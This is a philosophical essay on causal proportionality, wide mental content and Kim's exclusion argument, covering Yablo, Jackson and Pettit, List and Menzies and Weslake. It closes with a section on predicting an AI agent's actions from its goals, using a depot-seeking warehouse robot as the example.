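Russell meant this as an argument against the notion of a cause, but Yablo thinks it works better as an argument against superproportionality. Suppose Oscar's desire leads to a nerve signal, which makes his arm move. If a surgeon had produced the signal with an electrode and Oscar had wanted nothing, his arm would still have moved. If Oscar had had the desire but an anesthetic had blocked the signal, his arm would not have moved. Superproportionality therefore implies that his desire did not cause the movement. This result does not depend on whether the desire is wide or narrow, and nobody thinks that desires have no effects because nerve signals come after them.

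### How often a cause would survive

The opponent could restrict superproportionality to candidates that occur at the same time and place, so that Oscar's desire no longer competes with later nerve signals. Yablo argues that the restricted principle would still eliminate nearly everything.

Suppose, for example, that Sophie the pigeon pecks at a patch that is red and round, and that the candidate causes are its redness and its roundness. Whether either can count as the cause depends on what she would have done if the patch had had only one of these properties.

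| Red but not round | Round but not red | Survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Pecks | Ignores it | Redness |
| Ignores it | Pecks | Roundness |
| Pecks | Pecks | Neither, since each screens off the other |
| Ignores it | Ignores it | Neither, since neither screens off the other |

If all four patterns are equally likely, the chance that neither property caused her to peck is one half.

Yablo generalizes this to any number of candidates, *n*. He assumes that each candidate is as likely as not to screen off each of the others. To survive a particular rival, a candidate must screen it off without the rival's screening off the candidate in return, and the chance of this is 1/4. The chance of surviving all *n* − 1 rivals is then (1/4)^(*n*−1), and the chance that a given candidate fails is 1 − (1/4)^(*n*−1). Yablo multiplies these chances together to get the probability that every candidate fails:

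(1 − (1/4)^(*n*−1))^*n*

This comes to 56% for two candidates, 82% for three and 94% for four.

The table gave 50% for two candidates, not 56%. The difference comes from Yablo's last step, which treats the candidates' fates as independent of each other. For redness to survive, it has to screen off roundness, and for roundness to survive, redness must *not* screen it off. So two candidates can never both survive. The probability that one of them does is therefore just the sum of their separate chances, *n* × (1/4)^(*n*−1), and the exact probability that all of them fail is

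1 − *n*/4^(*n*−1)

if the pairings are independent of one another.

| Candidates | Yablo's formula | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% |

Yablo admits in a footnote that the independence assumption is not strictly true, but says that his formula is close enough. He is right when there are three or more candidates.

A more serious doubt concerns the figure of 1/4. Yablo says that any other estimate would only make it more likely that all the candidates fail. This is correct if what Sophie would do with a red patch that is not round tells us nothing about what she would do with a round one that is not red. If the chance of screening off a rival is *p*, then the chance of beating it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. But the two responses may be connected. If she responds to redness, she will peck at the first patch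 and ignore the second. If every pairing had exactly one winner, at even odds, the chance that no candidate beat all the others would be 1 − *n*/2^(*n*−1), which is zero for two candidates, 25% for three and 50% for four. Someone who believes that narrow content is what really moves people will expect it to win its pairings, and a calculation that assumes even odds cannot show otherwise.

The disputed pair, Oscar's narrow desire and his wide desire for water, is a more telling case. If Oscar had had his narrow desire without wanting water, he would have reached, as his duplicate does. If he had wanted water but thought of it as H2O, and had known that the glass contained H2O, he would also have reached. So each desire screens off the other, as in the third row of Sophie's table. Superproportionality therefore eliminates both desires, and can't support replacing the wide one with the narrow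 one.

Ordinary proportionality is much less destructive, because it compares a candidate only with its parts and with the things it is part of. In any such pair, like red and crimson, only one member can occur without the other, so one is always the better candidate. Yablo notes that under this rule candidates can all eliminate one another only if there are at least four of them, and that even then this will rarely happen.

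Opponents of wide content have two more modest positions available. For one, they can say that narrow content usually fits the effect better, without claiming that a worse fit disqualifies a candidate cause. Yablo can't consistently object to the form of this claim. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* points out that in 1992 he described proportionality as a reason to prefer one candidate to another, not as a strict requirement.

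Or they can leave proportionality aside and insist that only intrinsic properties give a thing causal powers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an intuitive reason for this. Causes seem to need spatial contact with their effects, or a chain of things connecting them, so wide causation sounds like action at a distance. But Yablo does not hold that water acts on Oscar's arm directly. Oscar's desire, like Davidson's sunburn, can be in Oscar, and nerves connect it with his arm. This answers the worry about distance, but it does not show that the desire's connection with water matters to what the arm does.

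### Three ways for a wide cause to fit

To answer both positions, Yablo needs examples in which a wide state fits an effect better than its internal rivals do. He offers three models, which first appeared in his 2000 talk *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, but in both papers he leaves the details for later.

In the *unity* model, something in the environment unifies internal states that otherwise have little in common. Yablo takes an example from W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto it. Many physiological states could count as the cat's wanting this, and the cat would have jumped in any of them. Quine calls the range of these states "gerrymandered", and he doubts that any manageable anatomical description could cover it, however much we knew about cats.

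In an example from Yablo, the wide belief is the better-fitting cause, even under superproportionality. He gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. An internalist might attribute the anxiety to his belief that he is in a place with wine, baguettes and unfiltered cigarettes. But he could believe that of Lyon and feel fine, or he could land in Paris at night, hear the pilot announce it, and feel anxious before thinking about baguettes. So the belief about Paris screens off the belief about baguettes, but not vice versa.

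The internalist chose a poor rival. Yablo's *complete* internal state at the time would have made him anxious in a replica of Paris too. But that state contains far more than his anxiety required, since he would have been just as anxious if he had learned where he was from a street sign. Yablo thinks the ways of believing oneself to be in Paris are too many and too open-ended for an internal description to capture the pattern.

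In the *matching* model, an effect depends on whether a person's internal state agrees with the world, and much less on the particular things that agree. Suppose Yablo wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. We could instead explain his win by listing the beliefs and the facts they match, such as his belief that salty snacks make people thirsty, which they do, and his belief that most people prefer regular soda to diet soda, which they do. This list is too specific, because he would also have won if the host had asked different questions about snacks, or if the facts and his beliefs had both been different but still matched.

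Egan would explain Yablo's win on the show by a narrow account of his mind together with a separate account of the facts. Yablo can reply that this combination also contains too much unless it generalizes over all the ways his mind and the facts could have agreed, and that the obvious way to generalize is to say that his beliefs were accurate. This is a good reply, but it defends the causal relevance of truth, not of wide content in particular. Yablo's duplicate on Twin Earth has accurate beliefs about Twin Earth's snacks and wins his own show. If beliefs had only narrow contents, which were true or false relative to the thinker's surroundings, accuracy would explain both wins equally well.

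The *tracking* model concerns agreement between experience and the world that lasts as things change. A fielder sees a ball and catches it a second later. Because she sees it, she is in a position to go on having accurate experiences of where it is, even if a gust of wind moves it. One could instead explain the catch by citing her visual experience as of a ball in a certain place, together with the ball's being there. But someone whose hallucination happened to be accurate would also meet that description, and she would miss the ball if the wind moved it.

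Yablo borrows another example from Timothy Williamson, in which a man keeps digging because he *knows* that there is gold in a mine. If he merely had a true belief, it might have come from false information that the gold was in one particular spot. He would then probably find nothing there, give up the belief, and stop digging.

Williamson has a similar example about a burglar who ransacks a house all night, looking for a diamond. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* describes his proposal to measure fit by the correlation between cause and effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 burglars believe that there is a diamond in the house they have entered, and that 40 of the 50 know it. Of those who know, 36 search all night. Of the 10 who merely believe it, only 2 do, because the others find evidence that someone has misled them. None of the remaining 50 burglars stays. The correlation with searching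 all night is about 0.78 for believing and 0.87 for knowing, so knowing fits the effect better even though it is more specific than believing.

The burglars who know and those who merely believe might have exactly the same internal states when they climb through the window. They later differ because the houses differ, and by the time one of them leaves, his internal state has changed. So tracking explains behavior over a period of time, or the success of an action, which is compatible with the claim that an internal state is enough for each movement when it occurs. Tracking also requires the thinker to remain connected to the object, as the fielder is to the ball. Oscar's connection to H2O doesn't meet this condition because it is mostly in his past.

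Yablo said he wanted to refute the objection even for behavior he shares with his duplicate, but only one of his three models, unity, applies to that behavior. The other two, matching and tracking, show that some wide causes fit better than their internal rivals, though the effects those causes fit best depend on the surroundings. The cat's duplicate jumps onto a replica of the roof, and Yablo's duplicate is anxious in a replica of Paris.

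### The disjunction inside a thin state

The unity model relies on there being many internal ways to want or believe the same thing. An opponent can use this against Yablo by joining them into a single condition. Let D be the condition of being in one of the internal states that could, in some possible environment, realize a given thin state. For Oscar's desire, D would be "being in internal state 1, or internal state 2, or internal state 3", and so on through every internal state that could be part of wanting water. D is narrow, because Oscar's duplicate is also in one of those states. Nobody can want water without meeting D, so D is a weaker condition contained in the thin desire, which is how Yablo defines an intensive part.

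Yablo says that thin attitudes "have no intrinsic parts to speak of". That is plausible if only natural psychological states count as parts, but not if every weaker condition does. If D is a part of the thin desire and screens it off from the reaching, the thin desire violates clause (i), just as the thick one did. Whether D screens it off depends on how broad D is.

D is enough for the act if every internal state that could count as the cat's wanting to get onto that roof would send it up. Suppose a replica had always stood there instead, and the cat had been in one of those states without wanting to get onto *that* roof. It would still have jumped, so D screens off the desire.

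Yablo's appeal to gerrymandered ranges is most naturally read as a reason not to count D as a part or as a possible cause. He has independent grounds for some restriction of this kind. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* considers a rock thrown through a window. If the rock's "being thrown or hitting the window" is part of its being thrown, that part screens off the throw, because the window would also have shattered if the rock had hit it without being thrown. This reasoning would imply that hardly any event causes anything. David Lewis avoided the problem by denying that there are disjunctive events.

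But the opponent can exclude this example without excluding D by requiring parts to occur at the same time and place as their wholes. This rule would exclude the disjunction of a throw and an impact, which happen at different times, but not D, which concerns Oscar's or the cat's internal state at one moment. Yablo could reply that the wide desire extends into the environment and so is not in the same place as D, but then narrow states would not be parts of thick desires either, and he has already said that they are.

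A complete ban on disjunctive causes is also controversial. Rubenstein mentions Carolina Sartorio's argument that some causes are disjunctive. McDonald discusses objections to the view that causation is essentially proportional, and calls the charge that this view admits disjunctive causes perhaps the most intractable.

Yablo's later work gives a more flexible answer by balancing proportionality against *naturalness*, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity between things. According to Rubenstein, Yablo holds that a wide cause and an internal one can each be a "local maximum" in this balance. Each contains some detail that the effect did not need, but removing the detail would make the cause less natural. If we drop the roof from the cat's wide desire, or the cat's exact way of thinking of the roof from its narrow desire, we get something like D either way. On this view, neither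 desire has to be rejected as a cause in favor of the other. Rubenstein's *Cohesive proportionality* also reports that many philosophers find it too demanding to count only one candidate as the cause, since a window can shatter both because Suzy threw a rock and because she threw something heavy.

Naturalness may not be the right standard, though. Suppose Sophie learns to peck at yellow things as well as red ones. Being red or yellow seems an artificially disjunctive cause of her pecking at a red patch. Now suppose physicists discover that all and only red or yellow things reflect a special kind of photon, which pigeons' eyes cannot detect. Rubenstein presents an example of this kind and notes that the discovery would make the property more natural but not a better explanation of her pecking. Similarly, if anatomists found an unexpected chemical marker in all the cat's roof-wanting states,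 D would become easier to describe, but it would be strange if the cat's desire for the roof therefore stopped being relevant to its jump.

One could also unify the states in D by their shared effect, but "being in a state that makes one jump" already includes that effect, and Fang the cat's being a letter-maker has the same defect. The internalist needs a description that is both internal and informative. Quine and Yablo give good reasons to doubt that there is one, but they do not prove that there isn't.

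When D is enough for the act, the appeal to gerrymandered ranges keeps D from replacing the wide desire as the better-fitting cause, provided that naturalness counts. It also shows that a particular narrow desire need not be the better cause. The roof is needed to specify which states belong together, but the appeal does not show that the connection with the roof contributes anything to the movement, because any member of D would have produced the same jump without that connection.

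D can be too broad. It includes every internal state that could realize the wide state in *some* possible environment, and these states may vary widely. Suppose hoaxers have brought a man up in Paris, taught him to call it "Rome", and persuaded him that it is famous for pasta. If his dealings with the city determine what his thoughts are about, then he believes, of Paris, that he is in it. Internally, he may be just like Yablo on a happy visit to Rome. So D also includes Yablo's internal state in Rome, which does not make Yablo anxious.

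D no longer screens off the belief about Paris. If Yablo had met condition D without believing that he was in Paris, it would most likely have been because he was in Rome or somewhere else he likes, not because a replica had always stood in place of Paris. In that case he would have been calm. The objection therefore fails even if D is a genuine part of the belief, and Yablo does not need to appeal to naturalness or ban disjunctions.

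If a person's anxiety depends only on their internal state, then a wide belief can guarantee anxiety in every possible environment only if every internal state that could realize the belief produces anxiety. In that case D would also be enough for anxiety. So if D is not enough, the wide belief is not strictly enough either. The hoaxed man, for example, believes he is in Paris and feels fine. Yablo therefore has to treat such cases as too remote to matter, just as he has to hold the lighting fixed when he says that a patch's being red is enough to make Sophie peck.

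This is reasonable, but if we hold the environment fixed, we can define a smaller disjunction, D\*, as the condition of being in one of the internal states that, with the world as it is, count as believing oneself to be in Paris. Every state in D\* makes Yablo anxious, so D\* screens off his wide belief. But D\* is not *part* of that belief, because the hoaxed man has the belief without being in any of those states. The larger disjunction is part of the belief, but it is too broad to screen the belief off.

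The appeal to gerrymandered ranges is strongest here. The members of D\* belong together because of their connections with an actual city, and someone who knew all about Yablo's brain but nothing about Paris could not tell which states to include. The belief about Paris meets both clauses of the principle, and its connection with Paris excludes the happy states of D. An opponent can still insist that D\* is the real cause because it is internal and accounts for the effect, but that argument requires either superproportionality or the independent claim that only intrinsic properties give a thing causal powers.

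How broad D is depends on one's theory of content. If a person's history is enough to determine what a thought is about, almost any internal state could have been a thought about Paris, and D will usually be too broad. If the thinker must also have a roughly correct idea of the thing, fewer internal states qualify, and D is more likely to be enough for the act. Yablo's defense against the disjunction is therefore strongest under the most extreme forms of externalism. But under those forms, a wide goal or belief also guarantees least about what a person will do, and predictions based on it depend most on a fixed environment.

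## Whether the exclusion argument survives the two defenses

Raatikainen's *Can the Mental Be Causally Efficacious?* describes the conflict behind the exclusion argument. Multiple realizability counts against identifying mental properties with physical ones, but reasoning about causes seems to show that they must be identical. Jackson and Pettit try to resolve this conflict by distinguishing causal relevance from causal efficacy, while List and Menzies, building on Yablo, try to do so by treating causes as difference-makers.

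### Explanation without production

Kim regarded the program explanation defense as conceding the exclusion argument because, as Demeter reports, he thought a programming property at most carries information about the causes of an effect. A falling barometer carries information about a storm in this way but does not help cause it.

Comparing Anna's desire to get to the post office with a barometer reading would understate the desire's connection to her action. If someone had pushed the barometer's needle down by hand, no storm would have followed, but Anna would still have crossed the road if a different brain state had realized her desire. Kim could accept this and still object that ensuring an effect is not the same as causing it.

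Jackson and Pettit answer that Kim's standard rules out far more than mental causes. Suppose a man dies after drinking tea laced with arsenic. Particular atoms, and ultimately whatever particles make them up, killed him, so on Jackson and Pettit's strict conditions the property of being arsenic was not efficacious. The firing of Anna's neurons was not efficacious either, nor is inflation when it reduces the value of a pensioner's savings. If lacking efficacy makes a desire a mere by-product, it also makes the property of being arsenic one.

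Kim denied that the problem spreads like this. He pointed out that a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its particles can, so its weight does not compete with their properties. The properties of arsenic might escape exclusion for the same reason. A desire and its neural realizer, however, belong to the same person, so they do compete.

In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) argues against Kim that if physical causes exclude desires from being causes, they exclude neurons too. Learning the neuroscience would not help someone predict Anna's behavior if they already had all the physical information about her, just as learning what she wanted would not help someone who already had all the neuroscientific information.

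Weslake also distrusts Kim's favorite metaphor, that a sufficient physical cause leaves mental causes with "no work left to do". If there were some work left, a desire would complete a set of conditions that was already almost enough for the movement, so the desire would be sufficient only given the other conditions. Most causes in most sciences are like that (striking a match lights it only if there is air), and it is hard to see why desires should have to meet a higher standard.

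In Pettit's later paper on the program model, the relevance of a higher-level property depends on the relevance of lower-level ones. The number of people in an elevator is relevant only because particular people can hold the elevator in place. But the relevance of those people does not make their number irrelevant.

In this reply, Jackson and Pettit accept the exclusion principle for causal production but reject it for causal relevance. Anyone who thinks that causing is producing will therefore say that Kim's exclusion argument succeeds. *Beyond Program Explanation* insists that mental causation should be as robust as any other causation. On Jackson and Pettit's view, it is exactly as robust as poisoning by arsenic, but only because they treat poisoning, too, as causal relevance without production.

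### When a higher-level cause excludes its realizer

List and Menzies make no such concession, because on their account causing is making a difference. They therefore revise the exclusion principle by replacing sufficiency with difference-making. On the revised principle, if a property makes the difference to an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it, or that it supervenes on, also does so. They hold that even this principle is only contingently true, and they work out when it is true.

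Exclusion can now run upward or downward. In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell (2017) illustrates the upward direction with Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet. If there are crimson patches around, a patch's being scarlet makes the difference to Alice's pecking and excludes its being red as a cause.

For the downward direction, suppose that Maria's pain makes the difference to her wince. Whether the brain state that realized the pain also makes the difference depends on the most similar situations in which that brain state is missing. In some of them she may have no pain, and there she does not wince. In others a different brain state realizes the same pain. If she winces in any situation of this second kind, the original brain state did not make the difference, and the pain excludes it. If she winces in none of them, or if there are none, the pain and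 the brain state both make the difference.

So the result can depend on whether Maria's nervous system has a backup mechanism. McDonnell discusses a case in which C-fiber firing realizes a pain that D-fiber firing would also have realized. The C-fiber firing caused the aversive behavior if the D-fibers would have stayed inactive without it, but not if they would have fired instead. It is odd for the causal status of one set of fibers to depend on what another set would have done.

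Downward exclusion also seems to clash with the idea that every physical event has a full physical cause. McDonnell reports Weslake's answer that the brain state can be sufficient for the wince without being its cause, and that sufficiency may be all physics requires. But Kim can then restate his argument in terms of sufficiency. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that showing the realizer is not a difference-maker is not enough, because an opponent may still hold that a sufficient physical condition makes the mental state irrelevant. The best evidence against that claim is the example of Sophie's crimson patch.

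Lei Zhong extended this strategy in 2014 to an exclusion argument about effects. That argument relies on the principle that whatever causes a property also causes either something that supervenes on it or something that it supervenes on. In McDonnell's example, a machine shows a pigeon a red patch whenever someone presses a button, but the shade is left to chance. Pressing the button caused the patch to be red but not to be scarlet, because another press might have produced crimson. If the machine shows green and blue patches when nobody presses the button, pressing it did not cause the patch to be colored either. So the principle is false if causes must be proportional to their effects.

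### Ordinary causes that fail the requirement

That proviso is the weak point. McDonnell argues that a strict proportionality requirement would make a great many ordinary causal claims false, and gives three examples:

- Socrates died because he drank hemlock. (Another poison would have killed him.)
- The window broke because Suzy threw a rock. (A brick would have broken it.)
- The baby woke because the dog barked. (A slamming door would have woken it.)

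The hemlock example comes from Bontly's *Proportionality, causation, and exclusion* (2005). Defenders of the proportionality requirement could reply that hemlock did make the difference if no other poison was available in Socrates' cell. But we are not told whether the trainers had a scarlet patch available when Sophie pecked at the crimson one. List and Menzies need alternatives like the scarlet patch to count in her case, and McDonnell sees no reason why they should count there if other poisons don't count in Socrates' case.

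Requiring generality also tends to remove individuals from causes. Suppose Lucy drops a rock and destroys a sandcastle. Any object with enough momentum would have destroyed it, so the proportional cause does not mention Lucy. But we need to know who dropped the rock to decide who is responsible for the damage. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* relays Carolina Sartorio's worry that leaving individuals out would disconnect causation from moral responsibility.

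Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, among others, object in *Against Proportionality* (2012) that the proportionality requirement favors disjunctive causes. For example, a plant might die if it gets less than one liter of water a month or more than ten. If it gets twelve and dies, the proportional cause seems to be its getting less than one liter or more than ten, but drought had nothing to do with its death.

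Backup causes make the problem for proportionality worse. Suppose Suzy throws the only rock and breaks the window, and Billy, who never misses, would have thrown it if she had not. Everyone in the literature agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window. But the window would have broken without her throw, so her throw fails List and Menzies's second condition. "A child threw a rock" meets both conditions, and so it excludes her throw just as red excludes crimson.

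Woodward can handle this case by holding fixed that Billy does not throw, since the window then breaks only if Suzy throws. McDonnell argues that Zhong cannot consistently do the same, because Zhong lets crimson replace scarlet when he evaluates the pigeon case, and Billy's throw would replace Suzy's in the same way. Another response follows David Lewis, who defined causation in terms of chains of dependence. Suzy's throw is a proportional cause of the rock's passing a certain point in midair, and its passing that point is a proportional cause of the breaking. But the throw then causes the breaking without being proportional to it, so this response gives up the strict proportionality requirement.

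Some cases need no second agent. When a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, half of the sledgehammer would have been enough. By the proportionality standard, the whole hammer's blow contains too much to be the cause, unless there is some reason to ignore the half.

Despite these failures, the proportionality requirement has some successes. In a well-known puzzle, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite seems to have caused the left-handed push, and the push seems to have caused the explosion, yet the bite did not cause the explosion. Proportionality solves the puzzle by distinguishing what the bite caused, which was his pushing *with his left hand*, from what caused the explosion, which was his pushing at all.

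Proportionality gives mixed results on omissions. Suppose someone's plant dies after neither the gardener nor the Queen of England waters it. The Queen's omission was not enough for the death, since others could have watered the plant, so proportionality rules it out as the cause. But it rules out the gardener's omission for the same reason, unless we treat everyone else's inaction as background.

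Justin Tiehen argued in *Disproportional Mental Causation* (2011) that Yablo's account has trouble with mental causes that are not proportional to their effects, and that any account on which mental states compete with their realizers will share the trouble. Suppose that one muscle in Maria's cheek twitched only because her pain had the particular neural realizer that it had. The brain state is then more proportional to the twitch than the pain is, so on a competitive account her pain did not cause the twitch, though it is natural to say that it did. Tiehen concluded that defenders of mental causation should reject the assumption that mental states compete with their realizers instead of trying to show that mental states win.

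### Good explanations and real causes

McDonnell, following earlier work by Weslake, takes the more cautious view that proportionality is a mark of good explanations but not a condition on causes. Drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death, though it may be more illuminating to say that he drank poison. Bontly is more cautious still, and treats proportionality as a matter of what is appropriate to say in a conversation. On his view, the claim that Sophie pecked because the patch was crimson may be misleading but true.

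Experiments on how people judge causes fit the cautious view better than the strict one. Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng (2000) had people learn which substances, varying in color and shape, make plants bloom. They tended to settle on the level of description with the greatest *contrast*, which is the probability of the effect with the candidate cause minus its probability without it. This measure favors proportional causes. Suppose a quarter of the patches shown to Sophie the pigeon are crimson, a quarter are scarlet and half are blue. The contrast for red is 1 − 0 = 1. For crimson it is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, because a third of the patches that are not crimson are scarlet and she pecks at those too.

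People can prefer to cite red as the cause and still accept that crimson is a cause, however. In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* (2022), Thomas Blanchard, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo reported three experiments that tested the exclusion principle more directly. They found that laypeople were willing to count both a multiply realized property and its realizer as causes of the same effect, and saw nothing wrong with the resulting overdetermination. These results count against Kim's claim that his argument rests on an intuitive understanding of causation. They count equally against the idea that a pain excludes its realizer as a cause. Laypeople could be wrong about causation, but the case for proportionality has always relied on judgments about examples like Sophie.

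McDonnell observes that if both the pain and the brain state are causes, proportionality no longer answers the exclusion argument, which is about causation and not about which explanation is better. A defender of pain's causal relevance can still use Yablo's first step, that the pain is part of the brain state, because it doesn't depend on proportionality. But that step doesn't apply to Oscar's desire for water, so weakening proportionality harms the defense of wide content more than the defense of pain.

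### Which alternatives count

Even the strict requirement gives no verdict on wide content until someone specifies the situations to compare. Take four of them:

1. Oscar wants water, thinks of it as the clear, drinkable liquid in the glass, and reaches.
2. Oscar has just had a long drink, wants nothing, and does not reach.
3. Oscar's duplicate on Twin Earth wants XYZ and reaches.
4. Oscar wants water, thinks of it only as H2O, knows that there is H2O in the glass, and reaches.

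His wide desire for water is present in situations 1 and 4, and the narrow desire he shares with his duplicate is present in situations 1 and 3. List and Menzies's two conditions then give these results.

| Situations that count | Wide desire | Narrow desire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Makes the difference | Makes the difference |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Does not | Makes the difference |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Makes the difference | Does not |
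| All four | Does not | Does not |

So a wide goal can be a difference-maker if only ordinary situations on Earth count, but not if duplicates on other planets count too. In ordinary situations, it can even be a better candidate than the narrow goal when people think of the same thing in different ways.

One way to fix the range is by how similar each possibility is to what actually happened. This favors wide content, because Oscar might easily have had a drink beforehand, whereas a world in which he grew up among lakes of XYZ is very remote. But similarity depends on context, and McDonnell reports Weslake's doubt that our causal judgments are sensitive to the details that would settle it. Most of us would say, without asking which shades were nearby, that the redness of the patch made Sophie peck.

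Interventionists can appeal instead to which changes are possible. Weslake explains that two variables can appear in the same model if it is *metaphysically* possible to set them independently, whether or not anyone could do so in practice. Moving Oscar's whole history to a planet with XYZ is possible in this sense, so this approach gives no reason to leave his duplicate out.

The plant example suggests a third standard. We count the possibility that the gardener waters the plant and ignore the possibility that the Queen does, presumably because watering it was the gardener's job. Norms and expectations of this kind would also lead us to ignore Twin Earth in most conversations. But they depend on the interests of whoever is asking, and a philosopher who asks whether the connection with H2O matters to the movement of Oscar's arm has made Oscar's duplicate relevant by asking. Once the question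 is clear, it has an objective answer, but there does not seem to be a further fact about which question is the right one.

Restricting the range to Earth also raises the problem of "piggybacking" described in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*. Black holes exist in every situation we would ordinarily consider when asking why Sophie pecked. So the combination of a red target being presented *and black holes existing* is present whenever she pecks and absent whenever she does not. By List and Menzies's conditions, this combination makes the difference, but the black holes contribute nothing. An opponent will say that on Earth the connection with H2O piggybacks on Oscar's narrow desire in the same way.

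A defender can use Situation 4 to reply. If people who think of water differently all reach for it, the connection with water does not always accompany the same internal state, whereas the black holes always accompany the same red target. This reply works only as far as internal states vary, and the opponent can still raise the objection about any one of them.

### Weslake's solution

Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded* presents the exclusion problem as four claims that cannot all be true: mental properties are distinct from the physical properties that necessitate them, every event has a complete physical causal explanation, some events have mental causal explanations, and a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties excludes any other. He rejects the fourth claim, the exclusion principle, without requiring causes to be proportional.

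Weslake works with *causal models*, each consisting of variables and equations that specify how each variable would respond to interventions on the others. On the version of interventionism he adopts, X is a cause of Y if it causes Y in *at least one* accurate model. A model in which X has no effect on Y is therefore not enough to show that X is not a cause of Y.

He first supposes that the brain state that suffices for an effect also necessitates the mental state, as Kim always assumes in his diagrams. Michael Baumgartner had argued that interventionists cannot then count the mental state as a cause. On their view, Maria's pain causes her wince only if an experimenter could change the pain without changing any other cause of the wince. Nobody could do that, because changing her pain requires changing her brain state.

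Weslake replies that an experimenter only has to control for factors that could vary independently. One reason he gives is that scientists already work this way, as Shapiro and Sober had observed. A doctor testing whether lowering a fever helps does not try to hold the motion of the patient's molecules fixed. Another reason is that every variable has others logically tied to it. If we had to hold all of those fixed, we could never change anything, and nothing would cause anything. Once we drop the requirement to hold them fixed, we can use a model that includes the pain but leaves out the brain state, and in that model changing the pain changes the wince.

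The reply does not work for dualists. They hold that physical properties do not necessitate pain, so the pain could change while the brain state stays the same. One model can then include both. If the brain state is sufficient for the wince, changing the pain in that model makes no difference to the wince. Weslake counts this limit as an advantage, since a physicalist would like an answer to Kim that dualists cannot use.

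Wide content requires a different argument, because Oscar's brain state does not by itself necessitate his wanting water. Weslake stresses that the point extends beyond Twin Earth. Functionalism also implies that the state sufficient for the effect does not by itself necessitate the mental state, and functionalism is one of the main reasons to think mental properties are distinct from physical ones. The relational case may therefore be the usual one.

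Oscar's brain state and his desire can vary independently, so they can appear together in a model. If we hold his brain state fixed in that model and change his desire by changing his surroundings, his arm moves as before, so the desire has no effect on the movement. But another model contains his desire and his surroundings and leaves out his brain state. If we hold his surroundings fixed in that model, we can change his desire only by changing his brain, and some of those changes will keep his arm still. His desire is therefore a cause of the movement in the second model, and one such model is enough to make it causally relevant.

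These two models correspond to the ranges in the table. The first includes the duplicate, while the second is limited to Earth. Under Weslake's definition, a property is a cause if it makes a difference in either model, so there is no need to choose between them.

Weslake himself thinks that this is too easy, and borrows a counterexample from Michael Rescorla. The meaning of what happens in a pocket calculator depends on its circuits and on how people interpret them. If we hold the circuits fixed and change the interpretation, the display stays the same. If we hold the interpretation fixed, we can change the meaning only by changing the circuits, which may change the display. The models are exactly like Oscar's, yet Weslake and Rescorla agree that meanings do not cause the calculator's outputs.

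He cannot solve the problem by ruling out every case with this structure. When someone lights a match in air, the presence of air depends on the presence of oxygen and the other gases, and only the oxygen matters to the flame. But the air surely helped to cause the flame. Interventionists must therefore explain why the air counts as a cause and the calculator's meanings do not, and give a reason to think that minds are more like the air.

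Proportionality cannot supply this account. The nitrogen in the air is as superfluous to the flame as the hats were to the elevator, and "more than ten people in hats" has the same structure, since the elevator moves if there are fewer people, even if they all keep their hats on. A strict proportionality requirement would exclude the air along with the hats, the calculator's meanings and Oscar's wide desire. Without the requirement, Weslake's definition admits all four. So the answer to the exclusion argument for multiply realized properties only partly works for relational ones. It shows that Oscar's brain state need not exclude his wanting water, but not that wanting water is a better candidate for a cause than having more than ten people in hats.

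History does not seem to separate Oscar from the calculator. His past dealings with water helped to shape his brain, but the intended interpretation of the calculator's displays also helped to shape its circuits, because engineers arranged them so that the displays would mean the right numbers. Weslake suggests that philosophers need to find principled limits on which models are appropriate, and then apply them to particular theories of what mental properties are.

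Jackson and Pettit could question the counterexample. If the effect to explain is that the calculator showed the *correct sum*, then the meaning of its states is relevant, because the same display would have been wrong under another interpretation. If the effect is only that certain segments lit up, the interpretation is as irrelevant as the hats. The example of Anna's cup of coffee involved the same distinction.

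## Predicting an AI's actions from goals about its environment

Jackson, Pettit and Yablo try to show that wide goals are causally relevant to what people do. Those who work with AI systems usually want to use goals to predict behavior instead. For example, they may say that an agent is trying to get into a particular server because they want to know what it will do next. This is a wide goal because the server is outside the agent. But showing that the goal is causally relevant would not show that predictions based on it are reliable, or vice versa.

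### Relevance, explanation and prediction

Suppose a warehouse robot drives to a depot. Its goal of reaching the depot may be causally relevant to its arriving there, but the goal doesn't necessarily explain everything about the trip. If the robot came in by the north door because a pallet was blocking the south one, an explanation of why it used that door has to mention the pallet.

A causally irrelevant property can still be useful for prediction, because prediction needs only a regularity that holds in the cases being predicted. If an elevator contains more than ten people in hats, that is a good reason to expect it not to move. A property can also be causally relevant to a past effect but be of little use for prediction. The drunk driver hit the lamp post because he was drunk, but most people who drive home that drunk do not crash.

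If a goal programs for an action, the action regularly follows the goal, so a predictor can ignore which internal state realizes the goal. This is the practical use of invariance under different realizations. But philosophers cannot tell by reflection alone whether a given robot's goal programs for its arrival, because that depends on the robot's sensors, its software and the building it works in.

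### A depot that sometimes moves

Suppose the robot has to work in 100 layouts of the same building. In 90 of them the depot is in its usual place, bay 7, and in the other 10 someone has moved it. The robot steers toward a pair of coordinates in its memory, its *stored target*.

An engineer could build such a robot in at least two ways. A *beacon robot* picks up a radio signal from the depot and changes its stored target whenever the depot moves. A *map robot* was given the coordinates of bay 7 when it was installed and has kept them ever since. The table shows in how many layouts each description predicts correctly.

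| Description and what it predicts | Beacon robot | Map robot |
|---|---|---|
| "It wants to reach the depot": where it ends up | 100 | 90 |
| "It goes where its stored target points": how it moves | 100 | 100 |
| The stored target, plus the depot's location: whether it reaches the depot | 100 | 100 |

In the 10 unusual layouts, the map robot drives to bay 7 and stops on a bare floor. We can predict this movement correctly from the robot's stored target, but we can't tell from that target alone whether the parcels will reach the depot.

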